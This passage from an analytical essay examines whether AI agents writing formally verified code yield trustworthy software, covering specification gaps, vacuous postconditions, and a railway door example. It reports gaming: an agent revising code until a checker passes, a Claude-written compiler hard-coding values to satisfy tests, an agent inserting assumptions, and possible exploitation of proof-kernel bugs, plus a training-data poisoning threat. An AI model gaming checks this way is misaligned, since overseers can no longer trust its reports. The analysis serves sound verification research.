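One way round this is to keep the exempt code in a separate layer. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had an agent write a program that simulates a simple RISC-V processor. The agent put the processor's 47 instructions into a core that it specified and proved correct in Rocq, and wrote the input and output code in ordinary C++. It finished in 30 minutes without human help. The proof covers only the core, and it applies to the C++ version of the core only if the tool that produces it translates correctly.

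Another way is to check the machine code. Compilers turn safe Rust, unsafe Rust and C into the same kind of instructions, so code must pass the proof whatever language it was written in. Leip (2026) takes this approach for ordinary Linux programs on x86 processors in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, and points out that it also removes the need to trust the compiler.

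But the prover then needs a description of the processor and the operating system, and a mistake in that description undermines the proof just as a false `pragma Assume` does. Anthropic's proofs, for example, assume a single thread, a fixed memory budget and a particular model of Linux.

The record therefore contradicts this premise for complete programs, since something always remains outside the proof. A narrower rule, that the agent writing the code can't grant its own exemptions, looks workable. DeepMind's system comes close to this rule, because it accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against an already approved specification.

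### Someone can write and review the specification

Tolmach and Klaus report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the model become the bottleneck. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with both, but other evidence supports their conclusion.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) examined programs that Claude Opus 4.7 had written in Dafny, a language with contracts much like SPARK's. On a set of short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition at all, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written specification. The method the researchers were reproducing did not require postconditions, so the model wasn't cheating by omitting them. But anyone who saw only the acceptance rate would have badly misjudged what the proofs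 established.

A postcondition can also be too weak to catch errors. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list. Its specification accepts any result that isn't negative, so a version that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. In their own system, which requires every program to refer to a specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

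Preconditions can also be too strict. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, includes a precondition from a language model that requires a number `k` to be less than the number of distinct elements in a list. A proof that relies on this precondition does not cover the case where the two are equal, which is also valid.

As a shortcut, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having the AI prove that a fast one always gives the same answers. This works well when such a slow program exists. De Moura also describes an agent that wrote a version of the compression library zlib and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. That property is short and easy to review, but it isn't a full specification, because two functions that copied their input would satisfy it without compressing anything. The agent's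 program also had to pass zlib's existing tests, which rules out functions that only copy.

People can review a specification of moderate size. At a hundred lines an hour, one person could review DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines in about 260 hours, a reasonable amount of time for software that protects millions of conversations. Reviewers will still miss mistakes. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a mistake in the trusted part weakened a theorem, and the company found most of its problems only after building a special auditing tool.

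The evidence for this premise is good where a published standard or an older program defines the right answer, as in cryptography and compression, but poor for software whose correct behaviour nobody has written down. Even the experts on SHOLIS gave up on a complete contract for their scheduler, and Keles considers it hopeless to look for a single notion of correctness in something like a user interface.

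### The checker still works when the author searches for whatever passes

MISRA C and SPARK were designed for programmers who make careless mistakes. An engineer who forgets a range check doesn't know which missing checks the tool can detect, so the mistakes are more or less independent of the tool's weaknesses. But when an agent revises its code until the checker accepts it, the search favours faults that the checker can't detect, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

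A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a checker passes 5% of faulty programs and every correct one, and that each author keeps trying until something passes:

| Author | Attempts that are correct | Faulty attempts that pass | Accepted programs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on a familiar task | 90% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Agent on a task it can barely do | 1% | 5% | 83% |
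| Same agent, after learning what the checker misses | 1% | 50% | 98% |
| Anyone, with a sound checker | any | 0% | none |

The agent in the second row needs about 17 attempts on average. Few engineers would submit 17 versions of a function they didn't know how to write, but an agent can do so quickly. A checker that was good enough for engineers may therefore be nearly useless for an agent on a hard task. Only a sound checker remains useful, and only for the fault it looks for.

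De Moura makes the same point when he contrasts proofs with tests. He writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", and says that a C compiler written by Claude contained values hard-coded to satisfy its test suite.

The claim is true of a valid proof, but the software that checks proofs may have bugs. Keles reports that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider that a language model may have exploited a bug in the kernel. De Moura's answer is to keep the kernel to a few thousand lines and check each proof with independent implementations of it. GNATprove has no such kernel to check the results of its provers, and an agent that rewrites a condition hundreds of times has more chances than an engineer to stumble on a fault in one of them.

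Nobody has published a count of how often this happens. Succinct never caught Claude adding axioms or cheating in its proofs, and says Claude sometimes proved a stronger theorem than it had to. Philipp's agent did insert assumptions. Neither case is much evidence about what a deliberate attacker could do. De Moura warns that someone who tampered with a model's training data could plant subtle vulnerabilities in everything it writes, and none of the language subsets was designed to stop that.

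The evidence supports this premise well for proofs that a small kernel checks, and fairly well for GNATprove, as long as the agent can't change the contracts. The evidence contradicts it for pattern checkers and for MISRA's undecidable rules.

### Code without run-time errors does no harm

Suppose that a railway company asks an agent for code that opens a train's doors if a passenger has pressed the button and the train is standing still:

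```ada
type Speed_Kmh is range 0 .. 400;

function Open_Doors (Speed : Speed_Kmh; Pressed : Boolean) return Boolean
  with Post => Open_Doors'Result = (Pressed and Speed = 0)
is
begin
   return Pressed and Speed = 0;
end Open_Doors;
```

The function is in the SPARK subset, can't cause a run-time error and contains no exemptions. Its contract states exactly what the company asked for, and GNATprove can prove that the function meets it. But if the train stops at a red signal on a viaduct and a passenger presses the button, the doors will open over the drop.

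The company can fix this by adding a condition that the train is at a platform. The program may still be dangerous, because the speed probably comes from a sensor that counts the turns of a wheel. If the wheels lock during hard braking, the sensor reads zero while the train is still sliding into the station, and the doors open. The verifier worked correctly in both cases, but the viaduct case reveals a gap in what *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the safety specification, and the locked wheels reveal a gap in what it calls the world model.

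An experienced railway engineer would probably have asked about platforms before writing any code. A language model may do so too, but the proposal doesn't require it, and a team that no longer reads the code has one less chance to notice if the question was missed.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with mistakes of this sort, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. This kind of search could well find the viaduct case, but it can't show that no others remain.

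Few supporters of the proposal would defend this premise as it stands. They could fairly say that ruling out memory errors is very valuable by itself, since attackers use them to take over computers, and that the hundreds of bugs Anthropic found show that many remain in well-tested libraries. The record supports that weaker claim, but not the idea that a program is safe to use because it can't crash.
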